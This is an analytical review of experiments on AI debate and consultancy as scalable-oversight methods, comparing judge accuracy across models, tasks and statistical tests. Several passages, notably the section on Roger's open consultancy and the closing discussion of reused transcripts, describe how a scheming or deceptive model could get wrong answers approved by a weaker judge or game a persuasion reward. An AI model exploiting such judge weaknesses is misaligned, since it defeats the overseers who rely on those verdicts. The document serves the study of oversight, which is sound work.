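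Gemma 7B read the same kind of debates as the other judges, with the same labels on the passages, and gained nothing from them. This suggests that, for debate to help, the judge must also be able to compare two short sets of evidence. The usual explanation assumes this ability, but a very weak model may lack it.

### Finding evidence and detecting bad reasoning

The strong quotations-only result is also a reason to doubt that these tasks test what debate is supposed to do. Irving and colleagues proposed debate to expose a flaw in a complicated argument, but on QuALITY the judge did better with quotations and no arguments. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to the dataset themselves, and add that extra rounds did not improve accuracy in the earlier study. This suggests that the opening statements already contained what the judge needed and that rebuttal contributed little. The analysis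 of human errors gives the same impression, since faulty logic by the judge was rare and missing or badly chosen evidence was common.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) takes the opposite view of the design, arguing that hiding the text forces the judge to decide solely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. Such a judge indeed cannot fall back on what it knows. But in the quotations-only test the judge's accuracy rose when the arguments were removed, so what helped it most was the debaters' skill in choosing passages. Choosing them takes some reasoning from the debaters, but using them requires much less reasoning from the judge than following a disputed proof would.

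Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided hidden texts for a related reason. They argue that letting only the debater see a text reduces a broad gap in ability to a single factor, so they used a strong model as debater and weaker models or non-experts as judges. They accept that ranking models by benchmark scores is also a limited measure of that gap.

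Kenton and colleagues also think that people who supervise an advanced AI may have nothing like the quotation checker. The best reply is that some real supervision involves material too long to read. A lawyer may have a record of many thousands of pages, and an engineer may have more log files than anyone will open. The supervisor holds these documents and can check a quotation against them with almost no effort. Two opposing models that each point to the passages most damaging to the other side would be useful, even if they did nothing more. Khan's team expect useful forms of debate to rest on such evidence, and suggest that other fields will need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

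The reply covers less than it may seem to. For the long scientific report that Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, verified quotations would help the reader with its length but much less with its science, because the reader may see the decisive passage and not recognise it.

The reply also depends on the judge being unable to read the material, but every judge in these experiments could have read it, and when allowed to, they did better than with any debate. The case for debate on long documents therefore rests on extrapolating from stories of a few thousand tokens to collections too large for any judge to read. Khan's team call it an open question whether their approach would work if debaters had to draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. They also note that a stronger model may have learned things in training that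 it cannot cite and that no tool can easily verify.

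## Tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see

Experimenters can also put a judge at a disadvantage by picking one that knows less or reasons less well than the debaters and showing both the same material. Researchers call this difference in ability a capability gap. It resembles the problem of scalable oversight more closely than a hidden document does, because a person supervising a very capable AI may be able to read every line of its proof and still not know whether the proof is right.

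The baseline for debate depends on the kind of disadvantage the judge has. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan's team compare debate with the judge's unaided answers when the debaters are a stronger model, and with consultancy when only the debaters have the text. If the debaters and judge are copies of one model with the same information, a gain from debate would be self-improvement. The team report that prompting alone does not achieve this with current models.

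Five of the nine tasks in the study by Kenton and colleagues are closed tasks, which consist of a question and two answers with no article. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro face a capability gap on these tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro does not.

### How each dataset became a choice between two answers

MMLU is a benchmark of high-school and college multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Kenton and colleagues paired each correct answer with a random wrong one. Like Khan's team, they left out the business ethics questions because these lack clearly correct answers. The closed version of GPQA, which omits the expert's explanation, also uses random wrong answers.

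TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to tempt language models into repeating popular falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues included it because a key hope for debate is that it will lead to truthful answers. A judge that shares a misconception will probably get the question wrong alone, but a debater that knows better can correct it. The question about the first AI to beat a professional at Go, for which a consultant argued for 1996, came from this set.

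PrOntoQA tests formal logic with artificial examples. Each question states some premises in plain English and asks whether a conclusion is true. For example, the premises might be that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, and the conclusion that Fae is not herbivorous. The dataset also supplies a correct step-by-step derivation, which Kenton and colleagues used as the right answer. To make the wrong answer, they negated the statements in that derivation, changing "is" to "is not" and the reverse. In the example, the correct derivation moves from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous, while the wrong one might begin with "Fae is not a cat", which contradicts a premise stated in the question. The judge needs no outside knowledge because it can check each step against the premises.

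GSM8K contains about 8,500 school math word problems. In one, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short Python programs for each problem and ran them all. They used a program whose output matched the known answer as the correct option and one with a different output as the wrong option. For Joy's problem, the correct answer is 5 hours, and a wrong program might return 300 because it never converts minutes to hours. The judge reads both programs but cannot run them.

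A problem can supply a wrong option only if Gemini 1.0 Pro got it wrong at least once in 32 attempts, so the easiest problems drop out. The wrong programs are also Gemini 1.0 Pro's own mistakes, which it may be bad at spotting when it acts as judge.

Kenton and colleagues list mathematics and coding as two kinds of gap but use GSM8K to test both. MMLU adds some mathematics questions, and no other task involves code. School arithmetic in a few lines of Python is a narrow sample of either subject, so the results are weak evidence about debates over a research-level proof or a large program.

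MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with images. In one example, the judge sees two pictures and has to decide whether only the left one or both are harmful to potatoes. The study drew on 2,035 questions that come with a reference explanation, so a later version could hide some text from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge on this task, so the results cannot show the effect of a capability gap between judge and debaters.

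The wrong answers in these datasets vary widely in quality. A negated derivation contradicts its own premises, a randomly drawn option may be absurd, and a faulty program may differ from a correct one in a single line. Kenton and colleagues pool the five closed tasks for their significance tests, so their main results average over these differences.

### Debate against direct answering

The results depend on the judge.

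| Judge | Tasks | More accurate procedure | p-value given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Closed | Direct answering | none |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | Debate | 0.037 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Closed | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | Direct answering | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MMMU (images) | No significant difference | 0.11 |

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges and conclude that debate helped them a little or not at all. Only the GPT-3.5 result significantly favours debate, and it is weak evidence.

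If debate made no difference to any judge, each test at the 5% level would still have a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Across four independent tests, one for each judge on the closed tasks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Half of those false positives would favour direct answering, so the chance of at least one that favours debate is a little under 10%. All four judges answered the same questions about the same debates, so the real tests were not independent, which probably lowers both figures somewhat.

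Researchers who run several tests often use a stricter threshold, for example by applying the Holm–Bonferroni correction, as Carro and colleagues do for their own results. Across the four closed-task tests, this correction would require the GPT-3.5 result to have a p-value below 0.025 at best, because Gemini 1.0 Pro's p-value is larger. The GPT-3.5 result misses that threshold, with a p-value of 0.037.

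The gain was probably also modest. Each judge answered 640 questions, 128 in each of five tasks. If reading a debate changed whether GPT-3.5 was right on a fifth of them, its p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a gain of about four percentage points. On the same assumption, Gemini 1.0 Pro's p-value of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about three points. If that difference also favoured debate, the two judges may have gained about equally, and the results would not be evidence that debate works for only one of them. Kenton and colleagues rate the two as roughly equal in judging ability, which makes a shared small gain more plausible.

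The image task is even less conclusive. With 128 questions and the same assumption, a difference must be at least about eight points to be significant, so a p-value of 0.11 is compatible with a moderate gain or loss as well as with no effect.

### Debate against consultancy

Debate beat consultancy on the closed tasks, an advantage that earlier work had shown only on QuALITY. This was expected, because deferring to a consultant assigned the right or wrong answer at random lowers a judge's accuracy more when the judge already knows something about the question.

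Kenton and colleagues contradict themselves on whether debate is significantly better than consultancy on the image task. In their main results, they call consultancy significantly worse than the other procedures, including debate. In an appendix, they write that debate and consultancy differ with a low p-value except on the image task, where they have only one dataset. They kept both statements in the version published at NeurIPS. The contradiction doesn't affect their finding that consultancy does worse than direct answering. But debate's lead over consultancy on images is best treated as unproven, so the claim that debate beats consultancy on all tasks has firm statistical support only for the reading tasks and the closed tasks.

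### A repeat with newer models

Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with much stronger models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerns whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market (true) or supported exploratory research (false). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each of the 100 pairs for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Neither debater had a text to quote from.

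Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and chose again afterwards, so the first choice serves as the direct answer.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
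| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Two other small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, though not significantly. The results resemble those from 2024, with one significant gain, several changes near zero and a clear loss for a very small judge.

Debate's advantage over consultancy did not reappear for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that judged both. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, and the two final scores did not differ significantly. Unlike Kenton's judges, the judges in this experiment had already committed to an answer, which may have made them less responsive to an opponent's arguments.

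### Reading 24 failed debates

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 transcripts, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, to find out why Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer in each.

In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater had often named the exact flaw in the other side's derivation, but the judge chose that derivation anyway. This is a problem for the theory that the honest side wins a debate by finding a point the judge can check, because here the judge often failed to check that point correctly.

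Gemini 1.5 Pro was both debater and judge, and as a debater it caught mistakes that it missed as a judge. This may be partly because debaters plan in private before they write, while the judge by default replies immediately with a number. But judges did not become more accurate when they reasoned in writing first, so the immediate reply explains at most part of the difference.

The TruthfulQA failures had more varied causes. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by reading the question in a way that supported its answer. In two debates the honest debater argued poorly, and in two others the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards an incomplete part of the question. The judge made a logical error in one case. Settling the last dispute required verified information from outside the debate.

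In some of the ambiguous cases, the judge may have been marked wrong for a defensible answer. This can happen when a question has two reasonable readings and the judge accepts the less common one. Direct answering uses the same answer key, but a judge working alone will probably choose the ordinary reading, whereas after a debate the judge has also read an argument for the unusual one. Debate can therefore lower measured accuracy on these questions without making the judge's decisions less reasonable.

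The judge's faulty logic caused 12 of the 24 failures, but it hardly mattered when Khan's team had people judge debates about stories they could not see. The comparison is rough because both the judges and the tasks were different. The difference fits the idea that a judge on a reading task mainly needs the right passage, while a judge on a logic task has to follow the reasoning.

The team's sample was small and included only failures, twenty-four transcripts in all. They did not check how often the judge ignored a correctly identified flaw and still picked the right answer. They also did not examine the errors of the weaker judges, which matter more for scalable oversight.

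### Judges that are too weak and gaps that are too small

Kenton and colleagues offer different explanations for the poor results with their weakest and strongest judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no better than itself.

There is good evidence that a judge can be too weak to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B gained nothing even on the reading tasks, where the debaters had a text that it lacked. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debates to about chance after them. The debates evidently contained something useful, because people who read debates on the same topics became more accurate.

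Judging well, however, seems to depend on whether a model can check an argument about the task at hand, which a high score on ordinary benchmarks does not guarantee. The PrOntoQA errors, for example, came from the most capable judge in the 2024 study.

The lack of a capability gap explains why debate did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not why it did worse after a debate than alone. If equally capable debaters told it nothing new, it could have ignored them and kept its original score. Something in the debates must have moved it from right answers to wrong ones, such as a persuasive false argument or an unfamiliar format.

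The 2026 results also fit this explanation poorly. Carro and colleagues consider the gap smallest for the proprietary judges, yet the only judge to improve significantly was one of them, GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model from the debaters' own developer, became less accurate, though the drop narrowly missed significance. One possible reason is that benchmark scores don't capture the whole gap, since a model from another company may lack facts that the debater knows even if their scores are similar.

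Even where a gap exists, it may leave little room for improvement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering alone, was right on 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the image questions. A debate is unlikely to give the judge knowledge that the debater lacks, so a judge that is already right 75% of the time could expect to gain at most about nine points on the closed tasks by adopting all of the debater's answers. Real debates will achieve only part of that gain.

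Carro and colleagues provide some evidence on whether debate helps more when judges start with lower accuracy. In another version of their experiment, they wrote a general belief about the topic into each judge's instructions. The belief was true in half of the runs and false in the other half, which lowered starting accuracy to between 50% and 54% for the five proprietary judges. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three changed by about 1.5 points or less. Debate therefore helped some judges with low starting accuracy but not all of them. However, these judges had been instructed to hold false beliefs, and judges that simply lack knowledge may respond differently to arguments.

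Together, the two explanations are also hard to refute, because any judge that fails to gain can count as too weak if it is at the bottom of the range and too strong if it is at the top. They become testable only if researchers can tell in advance which judges should benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a measurable condition of this kind for a related form of debate. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

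### Judges trained to answer questions

Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours direct answering over judging, partly because developers choose training methods partly by scores on benchmarks that ask direct questions. They also point out that the users whose conversations shape the training data mostly ask questions and expect answers. They think limited fine-tuning (further training on examples of a specific task) might teach judges to use debates well enough to do better than direct answering.

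They put six worked examples of judging into the prompt and saw no significant improvement. This is weak evidence that the problem is not merely an unfamiliar format. A few examples might have helped if it were, though six are a poor substitute for training.

Other researchers have trained judges, mainly on reading tasks. Radhakrishnan's 2023 update included supervised training of the judge on QuALITY, and Khan's team did some fine-tuning on transcripts of human debates.

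A later project, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, using human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. They estimate that roughly 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The trained judge was almost perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence closely matched how often it was right.

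So training can produce a judge whose confidence is informative even when some of its labels are wrong. But this supports Kenton's hypothesis only indirectly. The project used the same trained judge for debate and consultancy, which makes the comparison between them fair but does not measure how much the training adds over direct answering. Some of its transcripts also came from the hidden-story experiments of Khan's team, where the judge mostly needs to weigh quotations.

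More recent work has focused on training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the researchers reward debaters according to the verdicts of a weaker judge, which they do not train further. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) That design leaves open whether a trained judge would do better.

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a weak model on debates about a set of closed questions and another copy on only the questions and answers, then compare the two on new questions. The second copy is necessary because training on debates also teaches the judge some of the subject, which could improve its accuracy without improving its ability to weigh arguments. If the copy trained on debates did clearly better, the weak results of 2024 would look like a defect in the judges that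 developers can fix.

### Debaters trained to be honest

Kenton and colleagues warn that honesty training may handicap a debater or consultant that has to defend a false answer. This limitation is real, but it cannot explain why debate failed to beat direct answering. A weak case for the false answer makes judging easier, so judges would probably have done worse against a stronger one. The handicap may have reduced debate's lead over consultancy.

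GPT-4 failed to deceive judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, and another study also found signs of the handicap. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models persuade a judge more often when they defend a position they already favour. Yet in pairwise comparisons, raters gave higher marks for quality to the arguments that went against the model's own view. The questions were subjective, so the results concern a model's prior opinions and apply only loosely to known falsehoods. They do suggest that models can write a good case for a position they reject, but that the case may still fail to persuade.

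In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful models would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with a broader true or false stance on the topic. Kenton and colleagues told debaters in their prompts to persuade the judge and, after the opening round, reminded them not to concede, but included no such rule. Even so, in one of their published TruthfulQA debates, the model with a clearly flawed answer defended it by attacking the premises of the question.

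On the closed tasks, debaters were generally more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. This could be because the models were trained to be honest, or because lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is the basic claim behind debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest. If those models were also more persuasive when defending the correct answer, that would be much better evidence for the claim.

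## When the model chooses which answer to defend

Assigning sides is useful in an experiment, but a deployed model defends the answer it chose. Raters in RLHF also score answers that the model chose.

A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50% when the consultant's side is assigned at random. When the consultant defends its own answer and is usually right, the same judge scores well but approves every mistake the consultant makes. If that approval is used as a training reward, the model learns to repeat its mistakes and argue for them convincingly.

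In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give. In open debate, the protagonist does the same, and the antagonist must argue against that answer.

### Roger's argument

Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in March 2024 for expert models that might scheme, secretly trying to get wrong answers accepted, which is a worse problem than sincere error. In *Open consultancy*, the expert picks an answer and writes a justification. A non-expert judge then estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the developer trains the expert with that estimate as its reward. After training, the developer asks the expert to pick a side and uses its pick as the answer, without consulting the judge.

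Roger defends letting a model, even one suspected of scheming, choose which answer to argue for. The argument compares *c_c*, how convincing a case the expert can make for the correct answer, with *c_i*, the same for the incorrect answer. If *c_c* is greater than *c_i* and the expert knows both, it earns the most reward by choosing the correct answer, whatever it would prefer. Consultancy with assigned sides also needs *c_c* to be greater than *c_i* to beat chance, so letting the expert choose has almost no disadvantage. The exception is a question on which the false case is at least as convincing as the true one. If the two are equal, a schemer could pick the wrong answer every time without losing reward, while random assignment would still give 50% accuracy. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting the AI.

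He also argues that open consultancy can beat debate. In one of his toy models, the judge's impressions are noisy. The convincingness of the correct case has mean ε and that of the incorrect case has mean −ε, both with standard deviation σ, which is much larger than ε. A debate judge picks whichever case looks better, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the correct side wins only about 56% of debates. An open consultant cannot predict the noise, so it does best by always choosing the correct answer, which is more convincing on average. In effect, training averages out the judge's noise over many questions.

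Another of his examples is a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle. An expert with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half the time the result would count against that side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

Roger admits that the noise model makes unrealistic assumptions, including that an argument is equally convincing alone and next to its rival. The commenter who gave the example of the square root of 3 objected to that last assumption. In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers must add up to one, but in consultancy they need not, so there is no guarantee that the truth has an advantage. If the false case is more convincing, open consultancy does worse than consultancy with assigned sides, because a schemer will choose the false answer every time.

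Roger accepted that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, but thought it was unclear when and on which tasks this would start to matter. He estimated a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if developers trained the expert with reinforcement learning.

### How the 2024 study built the open versions

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate without generating new transcripts. For every question, they already had a consultancy for each answer and knew which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. On the reading tasks, they used the answer it gave when it could see the article. For open consultancy, they kept the transcript in which the assigned answer matched this direct answer. For open debate, they kept every debate and called the debater with the matching answer the protagonist.

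If Gemini 1.5 Pro answers 48 km/h to the train question, for example, the consultancy defending 48 km/h stays in the data and Bob becomes the protagonist. If it answers 50 km/h, the other consultancy stays and Alice becomes the protagonist, though the answer doesn't change either transcript.

Open debate therefore has practically the same overall accuracy as debate with assigned sides, as the team confirmed. The new label only lets them separate debates where the strong model chose the right answer from those where it chose the wrong one. The model chose correctly on 88% of reading questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

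The first published results contained an error. Roger commented on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum post that the weaker judges would have scored higher on the closed tasks by trusting the consultant. The team checked its code and found that it had selected the transcripts by the weak judge's direct answer instead of the consultant's. On closed tasks, the consultant had therefore been defending the answer the judge gave directly. The team corrected the plots on 11 July 2024, and the accuracy of weak judges under open consultancy rose to roughly that of Gemini 1.5 Pro answering alone.

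### What the judges did

On every type of task, judges followed the consultant's choice at least as often as the protagonist's. This sometimes made them more accurate.

| Task type | How often the model chose correctly | Overall judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, article hidden | 88% | Higher in open consultancy |
| Closed | 84% | Roughly equal for Gemini 1.5 Pro; higher in open consultancy for the weaker judges |
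| Images | 71% | Roughly equal for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge |

Judges were slightly more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate when the model had chosen the correct answer, but much more accurate in open debate when it had chosen the wrong one and another debater argued for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues plot these accuracies, like their main results, without printing the numbers.

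Under open consultancy, the weaker judges scored about as well as they would have by accepting every answer, so their overall scores are a poor measure of how well they judged.

### When following the model's choice pays off

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off between open consultancy and open debate. Suppose that in open consultancy the judge is right 95% of the time when the model chooses the correct answer and 20% of the time when it chooses a wrong one, and that in open debate these figures are 85% and 50%. If the model chooses correctly on 88% of questions, the judge's overall accuracy is 0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 20 = 86.0% in open consultancy and 0.88 × 85 + 0.12 × 50 = 80.8% in open debate.

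With these figures, consultancy gains 10 points on questions where the model is right and loses 30 where it is wrong. If *q* is the share of questions where the model is right, the methods are equal when 10*q* = 30(1 − *q*), so *q* = 75%.

| Model chooses correctly (invented judge) | Open consultancy | Open debate | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 88% |
| 84% | 83.0% | 79.4% | 84% |
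| 75% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 75% |
| 71% | 73.3% | 74.9% | 71% |

The last column also matters, because with these figures accepting every answer beats both methods whenever the model is right more than 80% of the time. Supervision raises average accuracy only if the model makes enough mistakes for the judge to catch and the judge rejects few right answers.

The real results partly fit this pattern. Open consultancy had the advantage on the reading tasks, where the model was right most often, and lost it on the image task, where the model was right least often. But the break-even point is not 75% for every judge, since the two methods were about equal at 84% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the closed tasks.

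Developers can calculate the break-even point only when they have an answer key. On the questions that scalable oversight is meant for, nobody knows how often the model is right. A developer who measures *q* on easier questions and assumes it holds for harder ones will overestimate it, and may choose consultancy where debate would do better.

### Why mistakes on wrong choices may matter more in training

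Average accuracy counts every error equally, whether the judge rejects a right answer or approves a wrong one. The hypothetical judge, with 88% accuracy, makes the following errors on 1,000 questions.

| Error | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a right answer | 44 | 132 |
| Approves a wrong answer | 96 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 192 |

With debate, judges make more errors in total than with consultancy but approve fewer wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues think that noticing when the stronger model is wrong is perhaps the judge's most important job in training. One reason, given in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, is that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That paper also found that consultancy makes judges agree with the model more often, whether or not its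 answer is right.

Switching from consultancy to debate avoids 36 wrong approvals but adds 88 wrong rejections, so debate is better if a wrong approval does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If the model chooses the right answer 84% of the time, the threshold is 1.75.

Nobody has measured this ratio, and the claim that wrong rejections only withhold a reward is probably too generous to debate. A model that often loses reward for right answers may learn to give answers that are easy to defend against an objection. A better argument for debate rests on the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers. In the invented example, the judge approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones under consultancy, a gap of 15 points. Under debate it approves 85% and 50%, a gap of 35. If these rates held for a right and a wrong answer to the same question,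 a model would gain more than twice as much from choosing the right one under debate as under consultancy. This is the same idea as the agent score difference, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes in place of accuracy. The gap also does not depend on how often the model is right, so a developer could compare the two methods without knowing *q*.

The judge's confidence matters too, because Roger's scheme uses the judge's stated probability as the reward. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues measured how a single judge's confidence changed during a consultancy or a debate. In consultancy, confidence rose from 57.4% to 73.4% while accuracy fell. Judges switched from the true statement to the false one in 22.5% of cases and from the false to the true in 20%. In debates within a single subtopic, confidence rose less, from 58.2% to 67.9%, and accuracy improved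 significantly. Judges switched from false to true in 20.7% of these cases and from true to false in 4.4%.

If a developer used the judge's confidence as a reward, the model would earn more reward in consultancy for arguments that made the judge slightly less accurate. The consultancy and debate figures may also differ for other reasons. Debates across subtopics had a smaller effect, with 20.2% of cases changing from false to true and 12.4% from true to false.

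### What the reused transcripts can and cannot show

Splitting results by whether the model chose the right answer also tends to separate easy questions from hard ones, because a model is more likely to choose wrongly on a hard question, and a weaker judge will probably find that question hard too. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with consultancy with assigned sides. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant defended the right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because questions the model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas random assignment ignores difficulty.

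The effect is strongest when Gemini 1.5 Pro judges closed tasks. The consultant then defends the answer that the same model gives when asked directly, so when the consultant picks a wrong answer, the judge tends to get that question wrong on its own too. The judge may approve the wrong answer without being persuaded by the consultant. This would lower the judge's score in open consultancy, but it wouldn't show that the judge is easily persuaded.

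Another possible explanation is that an open consultant may persuade the judge more easily when it believes the wrong answer than when it has to defend an answer it rejects. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive on subjective questions when they defended positions they agreed with. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare judges' accuracy on the same hard questions when the consultant believes the wrong answer and when it only has to defend it.

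Question difficulty does not explain debate's advantage on wrong choices, because the consultancy and debate scores come from the same questions. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because the samples are small. Out of 128 questions per task, the model chose wrongly on about 46 reading questions, 102 closed questions and 37 image questions. For a judge that is right half of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points on 46 questions and about 16 points on 37.

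The experiment also cannot show how a deceptive model would behave. It takes the model's direct answer as the one it would choose to defend, which is reasonable if the model answers honestly. A model trained to win would choose the answer that the judge is most likely to accept, and a schemer might choose a false answer whenever it expected not to be caught. Roger raised this point in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, and acknowledged that testing it would probably require fine-tuning.

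Roger suggested training a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its own side, then checking whether it learned to argue for answers it thought were wrong. In a harder version, the reward would include a small bonus for bad answers, to test whether training pushes the model towards honesty strongly enough to overcome the bonus. A version that needs less compute would draw eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger thought this version somewhat unrealistic, because it effectively gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge.

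Tests with models told to lie may also make judges look better at catching sincere mistakes than they are. In two stress tests in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a verifier model rejected most defences by a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer. In the paper's main simulations, on difficult science and general knowledge questions, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for only some pairs of models. The stress tests and simulations differ in more than the model's sincerity, so the comparison is only suggestive.

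Another weakness of open debate is that the antagonist has to object even when the protagonist is right, so on the reading tasks it defends a false answer in 88% of debates. These forced objections probably explain much of the accuracy that judges lose on right choices. In the invented example, removing them without changing anything else would raise the judge's accuracy on right choices from 85% to 95%. With a protagonist that is right 88% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy would rise to 89.6%. This would beat both consultancy and accepting every answer.

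Kenton and colleagues propose a fully open debate, in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may defend the same one. If the debaters are two copies of one model, the second will often repeat the first's mistake, and the judge would then hear no opposing argument on the questions where it needs one. Kenton and colleagues suggest sampling the answers again or rephrasing the question, but this would help only where the model is uncertain of its answer. Other researchers have since made the second model a critic that is free to agree.

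## How debater strength and debate settings affect the judge

In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues always used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and varied the judge. If developers relied on debate to supervise AI, the debaters would improve with every generation, and training would push them to win. A more persuasive model may be better at both defending the truth and lying, so debate remains useful only if stronger debaters make the judge more accurate.

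On questions that nobody can answer, developers cannot measure a judge's accuracy, but they can still measure a debater's persuasiveness by counting how often the judge picks that debater's answer. If persuasiveness and accuracy rise together, developers could train debaters to win and expect the verdicts to become more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported this link for debate on QuALITY, but in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues looked for the link on more tasks.

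### Rating the debaters

The researchers compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each debate had one turn, so the judge saw two opening arguments and no rebuttals. They sampled 512 pairings of debaters, an equal number from each dataset, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the debates. The pairings probably came from the eight tasks without images, 64 from each, because the other models could not take images.

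The team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If debaters *i* and *j* have ratings *E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ, then

expected win rate of *i* against *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ)/500)).

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time. If *i* leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.2, 10^(−0.2) is about 0.63, and the expected win rate is 1/1.63, or about 61%. A 200-point lead gives about 72%. Khan's team divided by 400 instead of 500, so a 100-point lead on their scale gives about 64%. Only the differences between ratings affect the expected win rates. An optimisation program finds the ratings that best fit the observed results.

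An overall rating does not distinguish between winning with the truth and winning with a falsehood, so Kenton and colleagues also treated each debater as two players, one defending the right answer and one defending the wrong answer. They fitted ratings for all ten players. The gap between a debater's two ratings is its advantage from defending the truth.

If the ratings fit the debate results well, the gap between a model's rating when it defends the right answer and its rating when it defends the wrong one determines how accurate the judge is when the model debates a copy of itself. Suppose the two ratings are 50 and −50. The honest copy leads by 100 points and wins about 61% of the debates, which is also the judge's accuracy. If training raised both ratings by 200 points, the model would easily beat its old self, but the judge would be no more accurate because the gap would still be 100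 points.

### What changed with stronger debaters

All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and more capable models tended to have higher ratings. On the reading tasks, the advantage from defending the right answer seemed to grow slightly with a debater's overall rating, and the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. On the closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy hardly depended on which model was debating. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters in reading tasks, where the judges cannot get the information themselves.

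A judge that ignored the debaters would produce much the same pattern on the closed tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge, answered 84% of those questions correctly on its own. If it gave the same answers after every debate, the model defending the truth would win 84% of the time, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 360 points. All five overall ratings would be equal, because each model would defend the truth about half the time. The truth advantage on closed tasks is therefore weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since the judge may often have known the answer already.

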